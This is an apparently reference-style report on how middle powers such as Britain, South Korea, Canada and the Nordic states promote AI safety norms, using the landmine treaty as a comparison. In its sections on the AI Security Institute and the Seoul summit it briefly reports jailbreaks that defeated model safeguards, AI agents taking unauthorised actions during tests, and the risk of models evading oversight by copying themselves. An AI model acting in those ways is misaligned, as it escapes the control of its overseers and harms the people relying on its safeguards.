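# Middle powers as norm entrepreneurs in AI safety diplomacy

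## What norm entrepreneurs and middle powers are, and how to test their influence

In AI safety diplomacy, governments try to agree on how to handle the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They do this through summits, declarations, shared scientific assessments and networks of government testing bodies. This diplomacy took its present form in November 2023, when the British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. South Korea and France hosted later summits, while Canada and Japan steered the drafting of principles through the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In September 2026, Finland and Norway called for control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

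Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI models, so the states that have done much of the convening and drafting in AI safety diplomacy have few or no frontier developers of their own to restrain. In international relations scholarship, a norm entrepreneur is an actor that promotes a new standard of behaviour, and a middle power is a state with real weight that cannot set the terms alone. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that such a state "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

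Opinions differ on how much influence these states can have. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. They are less sceptical themselves. They think that no middle power acting alone can write a binding treaty that constrains frontier laboratories, but that these states can build the operational machinery around such a treaty. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed AI talks up to the middle of 2025 and found that companies and campaigners take part, but states still set the agenda, negotiate the non-binding commitments and carry them out.

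### Norms and their promoters

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the starting point for most research on the subject, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" matters most because it separates norms from good advice. A state that breaks a norm draws disapproval or feels that it owes everyone an explanation, whereas one that ignores good advice looks foolish.

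Researchers cannot observe a norm directly, so they look for it in the way governments justify their actions. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the reasons the United States gave for keeping landmines in South Korea. If no norm against mines had been forming, American officials would have had nothing to justify. They also insist on separating the existence of a norm from any change in behaviour, because it is circular to explain states' compliance by a norm when that compliance is the only evidence for the norm. A summit declaration can thus be good evidence that governments now talk about AI in a certain way, but it leaves open whether any developer has done anything differently.

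Norms begin with people who promote them, called norm entrepreneurs. The rule that armies spare medical staff and the wounded goes back to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need a platform, usually an organisation, and a frame, which is a way of naming the problem that makes it look wrong. Opponents of female genital mutilation won little support while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. When campaigners changed the name and tied the issue to violence against women, they gained supporters.

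In this original scheme, the entrepreneurs are mostly individuals and private organisations. Governments are their audience, and the first ones they win over become "norm leaders". Calling Britain or Finland a norm entrepreneur therefore stretches the term. It also raises a question of motive, because Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain most entrepreneurs without empathy, altruism or sincere belief, and a government that hosts a summit may simply want prestige or investment. But they also describe successful entrepreneurs as calculating shrewdly how to change what others want, so mixed motives do not disqualify a state. It does have to promote a standard that others do not yet hold, and hosting a summit is not enough to meet that test.

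### The life cycle and the tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink say norms develop in three stages. During *emergence*, entrepreneurs try to persuade a first group of states to adopt the norm. If enough do, a *cascade* follows, in which other states adopt it quickly, often without a domestic movement asking them to. By then, the norm spreads by socialisation rather than persuasion, through praise, censure, and sometimes material rewards and penalties. Governments conform because they want to belong and to have legitimacy abroad, which helps them at home, and because their leaders want others to think well of them. At *internalisation*, people stop arguing about the norm, just as few now debate whether women should vote. Lawyers, doctors and officials absorb such norms in their training.

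The best numbers come from women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Twenty states were then about a third of all states, and Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively propose that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. A third of the United Nations' 193 members today is about 64. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that the threshold is a pattern in past cases and that they have no theory of why tipping occurs or when to expect it. Some norms never reach a critical mass. Temperance did not, although many of its campaigners also fought slavery and won women the vote.

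Whether a norm spreads depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm is less able to achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain were critical to the mine ban because they made landmines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without the support of every critical state, as the mine ban did without the United States.

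This criterion is hard to meet for frontier AI, where the critical states are the United States and China. A government with no domestic frontier developer gives up very little when it signs a declaration on frontier models, much as a country without landmines gave up little by renouncing them. Sixty-four such signatures would meet the numerical threshold but do almost nothing to achieve the norm's purpose.

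According to research that Finnemore and Sikkink review, norms also do better when they are clear and specific, when they fit with norms that people already accept, and when they protect innocent people from bodily harm, with a short causal chain between the act and the injury. A ban on landmines fits the last description, since a mine can take off a child's leg. AI norms are harder to argue for because the gravest harms that AI safety diplomats worry about lie mostly in the future, and the causal chain from a training run to a victim is long.

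### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars have argued over the term "middle power" since the Second World War. In *Middle powers*, Struye de Swielande sorts their definitions into four schools, based on function, capabilities, norms and behaviour, and notes that no one appears to agree.

Definitions based on capability rank states by population, economic output, armed forces or location and count a band below the top as middle powers. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) notes that the category remains subjective even with such indicators. It cites Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, who found it easier to say what middle powers are not. In his account, they cannot impose their preferences on the world or even on their region, but unlike minor powers they have the diplomatic means and the record of leadership to have influence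 in particular fields.

The behavioural definition comes from Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, whose 1993 book *Relocating Middle Powers* examined Australia and Canada. They define a middle power as a state that picks specific problems, builds coalitions and works through institutions. They distinguish three roles, which are useful for sorting out who did what in an initiative. A catalyst supplies the idea and the political energy to start it, a facilitator hosts the early meetings, sets agendas and gathers partners, and a manager builds the institutions and rules that sustain it. But this definition makes it true by definition that middle powers build cooperative coalitions, so the claim can't be tested. Higgott (2026) has since written that middle powers were never such good international citizens as the model suggested, and that plenty of other states seek compromise too. An opinion article,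 Pearls and Irritations' *The return of great power relations* (2026), credits middle powers with a part in the rules on landmines, small arms and chemical weapons but adds that they have oversold their achievements.

A third approach relies on self-description. Higgott suggests that perhaps only states that nominate themselves should count as middle powers. This captures how governments use the label, most visibly in Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's speech at Davos in January 2026, but it lets any state qualify just by claiming the label.

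Britain, France and India, three of the states that matter most in AI diplomacy, are hard to classify. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and permanent, veto-holding seats on the UN Security Council, which is more than Evans's description allows. Yet Pearls and Irritations lists Britain beside Canada, Australia and the Scandinavians as a practitioner of middle power diplomacy, and the analyst Cliff Kupchan classes France as a middle power, "somewhat cavalierly" in Higgott's opinion. India has nuclear weapons and the world's largest population. Higgott counts it among the middle powers of the global south, while Bower (2015), in *Norms without the great powers*, groups it with China and Russia as an emerging global leader.

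AI also changes which countries count as middle powers. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still affect how companies deploy their models through its market, regional influence or regulation. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but with less computing power than the Californian legal threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to mark the frontier. Britain is also hard to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its owner is in California. Since the question here is whether anyone outside the two leading AI countries can influence them, this report uses a broad definition. Below, a middle power is any influential state other than the United States and China, which are the great powers in AI.

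### A worked example: the landmine treaty of 1997

Middle-power diplomats like to cite the landmine ban, which researchers have followed for nearly thirty years. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*, the effort began in 1992, when six non-governmental organisations launched a campaign to ban anti-personnel mines, the kind a person sets off by stepping on them.

From 3 to 5 October 1996, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for states that favoured eliminating anti-personnel mines. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*, written soon afterwards, records that 48 of them agreed to a declaration calling for a binding ban as early as possible. Lloyd Axworthy, the Canadian foreign minister, then went beyond what they had agreed and challenged the delegates to return in December 1997 to sign a finished treaty. *The Ottawa Process*, a review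 of the campaign's lessons for non-governmental organisations, notes that many of the government representatives criticised him for this, although the governments they represented, which included the United States, favoured a ban.

Canada set a deadline and negotiated with willing states outside the UN's standing disarmament forum, where any member can block an agreement. It also worked openly with campaigners. Peace Magazine described the Ottawa meeting as the first to bring governments and advocates of a total ban together to plan strategy. In Cooper and colleagues' terms, Canada was the catalyst through Axworthy's challenge and a facilitator through its conferences. It shared that work with a core group of states, including Norway, which hosted the final negotiation in Oslo.

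Support grew from about fifty governments to over a hundred, by the reckoning of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017). Finnemore and Sikkink locate the tipping point in May 1997, when sixty states, about a third of the total, backed the ban. France and Britain came over in the middle of the year. Eighty-nine states adopted the text in Oslo in September, and 122 signed it in Ottawa in December, fourteen months after Axworthy's challenge. (Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the treaty that month. Ratification came later for nearly all of them; Arms Control Today's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty* names Canada, Ireland and Mauritius as the first three.)

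The great powers stayed out of the treaty, though China and Russia sent observers to the signing. The United States announced on 18 August 1997 that it would take full part in the Oslo talks, but pulled out about a month later. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judged that the episode led to no substantive change in the text. The negotiators had chosen a complete ban without the United States over a weaker one that included it. The US representative in Ottawa said that his country could sign if it found alternatives to its mines in Korea and to an anti-tank system that contained anti-personnel charges.

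Yet Bower finds that the treaty changed behaviour even among non-members, including the United States, contrary to the usual assumption that great powers ignore institutions they dislike. The later record partly supports him. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that, until recently, the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, transferred them only to Ukraine, in 2024, and paid more than any other country to clear them. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports extensive use by Russian forces, and FCNL, an American Quaker lobbying group, still lists China as a producer. So the norm influenced only one of the three large non-members, the United States, which was the one that had considered joining.

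Even that gain has proved reversible. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, rescinded the restrictive policy of 2022 and opened the way to using mines without geographic limits. Later that month Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the mine-ban treaty. According to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, Finland was due to follow on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The five departures reduce the number of parties from 166 to 161. All five states cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said that withdrawal would let the country plan to bring the mines back. Finland is leaving a norm that middle powers built while it promotes another on frontier AI.

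The withdrawals complicate the idea that a norm can cascade safely without a great power. Russia's absence did not stop the treaty in 1997, but in 2025 Russia's conduct gave its neighbours, for whom it had always been a critical state, their reason to leave.

### Objections to the life-cycle model

Crowley-Vigneau, Baykov and Wohlforth (2023) place the norm life cycle among the initial models of the 1990s and note that research has since moved beyond them. Much of the later criticism concerns how a norm's content changes as it spreads. The three-stage model treats a norm as fixed while more and more states adopt it. In response, Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True argued in 2012 that norms are works in progress, and that they often spread because they are loose enough for governments to interpret them differently. This seems to conflict with the finding that clear and specific norms do best,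 but the two claims are compatible if they describe different kinds of success. Governments sign a vague text more readily, but they have less room to evade a precise one afterwards. There is therefore some reason to suspect that an AI declaration nearly every government can sign will be easy to evade.

States also argue over the meaning of precise norms. The mine ban is about as clear as a norm can be, but in July 2025 Ukraine, a party to the treaty, announced that it would "suspend the operation" of it during the war. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Hegseth's memorandum relies on a category of "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty also bans.

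Critics also complain that the model treats opponents as latecomers. Finnemore and Sikkink do say that a new norm has to compete with existing norms and interests, but once the cascade starts, they treat holdouts mainly as states that have yet to be socialised. Opponents can organise too. In 2016 the political scientist Alan Bloomfield called them "norm antipreneurs" and argued that they often have the easier job, since they defend what already exists and only need to block change. The exits from the mine treaty had some of this organised character, and together they look like a small cascade in reverse, which the model's three stages don't account for. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April, and all five governments submitted their withdrawal notices between 27 June and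 20 August.

The model's defenders can fairly reply that some 161 states remain bound and that the states that left took great pains to justify leaving. By Finnemore and Sikkink's own test, such justification is a sign that the norm still has force. The life cycle still describes how norms can spread, but it is a poor guide to how long they last, and many quick signatures do not guarantee that the later stages will follow.

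### Four levels of influence and four tests

"Influence" can mean anything from a minister appearing in a group photograph to the cancellation of a weapons programme. The scale in the table, devised for this reference, separates such cases by grading how a great power responds to an initiative that others have promoted. The right-hand column applies the scale to the United States and landmines.

| Level | The great power's response | The United States and landmines |
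|---|---|---|
| It attends | Sends officials to the talks | Attended in Ottawa in 1996, joined and left the Oslo talks, observed the signing |
| It signs | Endorses the agreed text | Never signed |
| It builds | Sets up an institution or procedure | Wrote national limits on mines, then rescinded them in 2025; funded mine clearance |
| It accepts a cost | Gives up something that it would otherwise have done | Made no new mines and almost stopped using and transferring them, for some two decades |

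A great power need not go through these levels in order. The United States never signed, yet it still went without a weapon that its officials said they needed in Korea. It is easier for a government to do the opposite, attending every meeting and signing every text because none of them requires it to do anything.

The scale records what happened but not why. To credit a middle power with a great power's action, one has to show that the middle power's initiative contributed to it. Four tests help establish this.

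The timing test is the easiest to apply. The action must come after the initiative, because an initiative cannot have caused something already under way. The American decision to enter the Oslo talks passes, since it came after the tipping point of May 1997 and after Britain and France changed their minds. American interest in the idea of a ban fails the test, because President Bill Clinton championed it early on. Passing proves little, though, since many things that happen after a summit would have happened without it.

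Borrowed wording is stronger evidence of influence. If a national policy repeats a definition, list or threshold that first appeared in the sponsor's text, somebody in that government had probably read it. The American landmine policy of 2022 is a very clear example, because it declared that the United States would align its practice outside the Korean peninsula with key provisions of the Ottawa treaty. The test misleads when both texts copy from a common source, and it can overstate a sponsor's influence when a policy keeps the sponsor's phrases but omits the obligations.

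The reasons officials give for their decisions can also be evidence of a norm's influence. When American officials cited Korea to explain why they refused the treaty, they showed that the norm still influenced Washington. However, diplomats are polite to their hosts, so their praise for a summit is weak evidence. A stated reason deserves more weight when it is inconvenient for the speaker or appears in a document that wasn't meant for the hosts.

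The hardest test of a middle power's influence is to look for other causes. Between September and December 1997, the number of states behind the mine treaty rose from 89 to 122. Canadian diplomacy may have contributed, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines also won the Nobel Peace Prize during those months. Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled that most campaigners had hoped only to hold the original 89, and that after the prize they met ministers and heads of state instead of junior embassy staff. The organisation was part of the campaign and has reason to rate the prize highly, but Canada's share of the increase is still impossible to isolate. The same problem is worse in AI. A testing institute that opens in Washington or Beijing after a summit may owe something to the summit, but it may equally result from a domestic plan already in draft or a new model that alarmed officials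 in many capitals at once.

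## Britain: the Bletchley summit, a safety institute and a scientific report

In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that his country would host a summit on the risks of frontier AI, as UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023) reported. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, held it on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre outside London. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a common declaration. Within a day, Britain had therefore achieved the first two levels of influence, attending and signing, with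 both great powers.

### How Washington and Beijing came to endorse one text

Britain invited China as well as its allies. The allies alone would probably have agreed more easily, but their declaration would have lacked a state critical to any norm on frontier AI. In its summary, the UK government made the case for a wider guest list diplomatically, reporting that many participants agreed that frontier risks require governments to work beyond their usual groupings, with states whose views and interests differ from their own. The British chair also extended a small courtesy to China by listing its Global AI Governance Initiative alongside South Korean and African proposals.

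The invitation did not settle how far to include China. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) counts this among the hardest questions at the closed session that ended the summit. He attended as president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank whose staff had helped the British with parts of the summit. The attendees he names include Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris, the leaders of the European Commission and Italy, and the heads of frontier laboratories, but no Chinese official.

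The summit's narrow subject probably made agreement easier, since governments that disagree about censorship or privacy can still agree that nobody should get help from a chatbot in making a pathogen. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. The signatories worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they mention "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone intends it or the developers lose control of a model. They raise bias, privacy and human rights early in the text, but limit the agenda for joint work to frontier risk.

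Cuéllar reports that some delegates wanted more attention to already observable harms, such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs, while others cared more about whether poorer countries would share in the benefits of AI. The British chair recorded these objections and answered that governments could work on present and future harms at the same time.

The declaration commits its signatories to very little. They "resolve" to cooperate, to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024. They affirm that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and they "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The text contains no capability threshold, no duty to report and no penalty. It also says twice that governments may proceed according to "national circumstances and applicable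 legal frameworks", which allows the United States and China to endorse the same wording while acting differently. This flexibility fits Krook and True's argument that vague norms spread easily.

Participants also discussed stricter ideas. Several said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One suggested that governments treat a model as dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release. Participants also raised testing models early in their training and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The chair listed all these ideas as topics for later summits.

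### The agreement on testing

The most specific result was a separate plan for safety testing, which came on the second day. Participating governments committed, "depending on their circumstances", to build up their own capacity to evaluate models, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. In late 2023 it was new for governments to expect to examine a commercial AI model before its public release, and this is the best reason to call Britain a norm entrepreneur rather than just a good host.

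Accounts differ on which governments accepted the plan for testing before release. Cuéllar writes that all 28 did, and names China among them. The UK government says only that "a number of countries" agreed. The UK version is more credible, because Britain chaired the summit and had an incentive to report the largest number it truthfully could. China's endorsement of the declaration is therefore no evidence that it accepted testing before release.

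The United States announced its own AI safety institute at about the same time as Britain. Cuéllar also credits the summit with spurring a White House executive order that required certain companies to disclose large training runs and test results. But the order came out a few days before the summit, and American officials must have been drafting it for some time, so the British invitation may have affected its timing more than its content.

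### A report that scientists write and governments advise on

At Bletchley the governments also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain's science and technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group. Academics write the text, and participating countries send government representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel. All the countries at the summit, including the United States and China, welcomed the project in advance, but this did not mean they accepted the report's findings.

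The idea behind it is that governments can't negotiate sensibly over a danger they describe differently. In 2023 a handful of companies held much of the knowledge about frontier models, and the UK government called the general understanding of these models fragmented and incomplete. Cuéllar hoped the panel would become a permanent body for scientific assessment. The UN has since created its own panel for that purpose.

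The British government soon used the report at home. A ministerial statement of February 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), cited that year's edition for its warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them. The statement then argued that Britain's testing institute was critical for dealing with such risks. The government was therefore using a report it had commissioned to justify an institute it ran. This is no reason to doubt the science, but it is not evidence that the report had influence abroad.

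More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio's direction. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, they found that AI capabilities were still improving fast and that gaps in how developers and governments manage the risks could lead to harm. BetaKit, a Canadian technology outlet, was covering a discussion of the report at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026. Bengio told the meeting by video that Canada and its allies could keep shaping a safer course for AI. Other speakers, anonymous under the event's rules, proposed an authority over AI companies that would be independent of both Washington and Beijing. One adviser thought Canada could do little alone. If Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, the adviser said, "nothing would happen", because the country lacked the chips to give the demand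 any weight.

The Ottawa meeting is a fair example of how the report helps its sponsor. The report gives officials from like-minded countries a common set of facts and an occasion to meet on British premises. Its effect on great powers is harder to judge, because a government can accept every finding about rising capabilities and conclude that it should build faster.

### What the institute can do

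Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and described it as the first in the world. *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the institute's three founding functions as testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments and other parties. The plan was to have tests ready for the models that companies would release in 2024.

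In May 2024 the institute had just over 30 staff in London and was about to open an office in San Francisco, close to the laboratories whose models it tests, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, claimed that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks. In the same speech, published by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he gave the institute its present name, the AI Security Institute. Its scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control, but not bias or free speech. Press reports at the time put its budget at £50 million. In September 2026 it was still the best-funded government body of its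 kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The money and staff have let the institute repeat its tests on successive generations of models and measure how they change. Its first published results, in 2024, covered five public models. Basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, worked on all five, and none of the models could carry out long tasks without human supervision. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* sets out the main figures from a later review of two years of testing. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Safeguards also improved. Between two generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed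 to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, though they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

In an August 2026 evaluation, the institute had AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools, look for security vulnerabilities. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. These figures come from Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary, which does not describe the actions. They are some evidence for the concern about "unintended issues of control" that governments had written into the Bletchley text three years earlier, when few systems could take unauthorised action of any consequence. But the tasks invited the models to break into things, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave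 in an office.

The institute needs developers' consent to run tests like these before release, and it has voluntary agreements with the major companies. This arrangement worked well enough for most of the institute's existence. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. But a company can withdraw its consent, and its own government can pressure it to do so.

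### The American block on early access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted set of American organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the British institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that nobody outside the United States had received the model. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, before its public release.

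Later that month the cause began to look political. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official's explanation that "they're American companies". The official also said this was standing policy for every new frontier model, although the institute had just tested Astra. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. In public the British government said only that it continued to work closely with the United States and both companies.

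The timing embarrassed Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who had spent that week at the UN offering the institute as a centre for global work on AI safety. Yet White House officials took for granted the norm that Britain had promoted in 2023, that a government should examine a frontier model early. They wanted their own government to go first, and they could arrange this by asking two companies, without passing a law or telling the other Bletchley signatories.

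The block lasted a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed itself. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, relayed the report without a response from the president's spokespeople or the two companies. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Asked how long this access would last, he said that a country that depends on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers had never admitted to a wider loss of access.

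The public evidence for the reversal comes from the British side and is weaker than the headlines suggest. Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, which belongs to Google, and Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. He said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he did not say whether it had now received the ones Anthropic had kept back.

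It is also unclear why the United States changed its position. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Narayan himself thanked King Charles III, who had brought ministers and technology executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But the Trump administration was already moving in this direction. Two days before the Telegraph's story, its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Reuters interpreted the reversal as a sign that the United States was softening its stance on international safety work in general. British diplomacy may well have helped, and no other government is known to have obtained the same favour. But Washington can grant this favour to a close ally without accepting that foreign governments have any right to test American models.

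### Between Washington and the other middle powers

British ministers have long been aware of this dependence, which largely explains why the country that convened Bletchley has since been reluctant to join initiatives led by others. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the joint statement of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 states, including China, approved. Kyle renamed the institute the same week. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*, which relays a British press report in Spanish, links both moves to a strategy of staying close to Donald Trump at the start of his trade war. Some in London hoped that agreement on AI would spare Britain in other areas. Herman Narula, who runs a British AI company, doubted that the country had much to trade except access to its market.

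In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, promised to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but denied that this would weaken Britain's relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She thus described Britain as a middle power, a label that scholars hesitate to give it. Three months later Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued that a strategy of closeness to Washington alone was looking less sensible by the day.

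The choice became awkward on 21 September 2026, when Finland and Norway published their call for control of frontier AI. Twenty-two leaders initially endorsed it, but Britain's was not among them (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The call asks for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to test models properly. Britain had done more than any other state to make such testing normal, and participants at its own summit had said that voluntary testing would one day need to be required by law.

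Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that he thought the government wanted to stay in step with the United States partly because of the institute's special access to American models. He still saw no reason not to sign, and suggested that Britain then broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the text. If Jones is right about the motive, the institute has become a reason for caution, because Britain has special access to lose and Finland does not. Within days of the Nordic call, however, Britain learned that staying silent had not protected it.

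Burnham has focused on a different forum, the G20 group of large economies. He told the UN on 22 September that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and put AI at the heart of its G20 presidency in 2027. The leaders are to meet in Manchester. The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026) reports that he wants them to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, which would cover transparency and access to models. Mint's *British PM says warnings about AI must be heeded* says that companies will be harder to win over than governments.

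The Nordic sponsors would also like to use Britain's G20 presidency. *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, asked for the discussion to be taken forward during that presidency and in the G7. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums. They also agreed to share testing methods between the AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart. The statement is not binding, but Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that a more detailed memorandum should follow.

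The G20 has a major advantage over the Nordic call because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so any member could block an agreement on frontier AI if Britain takes the issue there, as it proposes. Canada got its landmine treaty by moving the negotiations out of a forum where any member could block them. Trump has already dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

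## South Korea: the Seoul summit and the companies' safety commitments

On 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley, South Korea and Britain co-chaired a second AI summit. President Yoon Suk-yeol led the leaders' session by video link from Seoul, as Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported, and ministers met the next day. Governments issued three texts, and a group of AI companies signed a fourth. The companies' text has mattered most since then because it set a task with a deadline, and outsiders could check which companies had done it on time.

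### Four texts and who signed them

| Text | Signatories | From the United States | From China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | Government signed | None |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science | The same | Government signed | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Government signed | Not on the published list |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Nine companies, later eleven | One company, later three |

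The leaders' declaration came from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. They annexed the Statement of Intent, in which they planned to exchange test methods, data sets and information about models. The ministers' statement, reproduced with the others in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gives more detail about danger and names two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might help non-state groups make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission.

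The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers had more cautiously described an "ambition" to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

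China had signed at Bletchley but did not join the leaders' declaration at Seoul. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) reports that Chinese representatives attended the ministerial session and signed its statement, but the published text does not list China among its 27 countries. On the four-level scale, the United States therefore counts as having signed at Seoul and China as having only attended. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China signed the next summit's text, in Paris.

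### Innovation and inclusion

Britain had focused the Bletchley agenda mainly on frontier risk. Korea added innovation and inclusivity, and the leaders' declaration calls these and safety "interrelated goals". The ministerial statement has a section on each. Under innovation, ministers promised to help small firms and universities get access to AI resources, and they encouraged low-power AI chips. Korea is a major chipmaker, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada traces the passage on low-power chips to Korea's own plans. Under inclusivity, ministers promised AI education, joint research with developing countries and a fairer distribution of benefits. Fourteen companies agreed to a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge on responsible development and shared benefits.

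Some delegates at Bletchley had asked for this kind of wider agenda. It gave governments such as Kenya, Rwanda and Chile, which have no frontier developer to regulate, a reason to sign a text about frontier AI. The ministers at Seoul still described severe risks more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had, so the wider agenda did not crowd out safety on paper. But by making safety one of three goals, Korea made it easier for later hosts to put innovation and inclusivity first.

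### What the companies promised

The companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's public policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to build or release, and what the company will do in that case. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text of the commitments.

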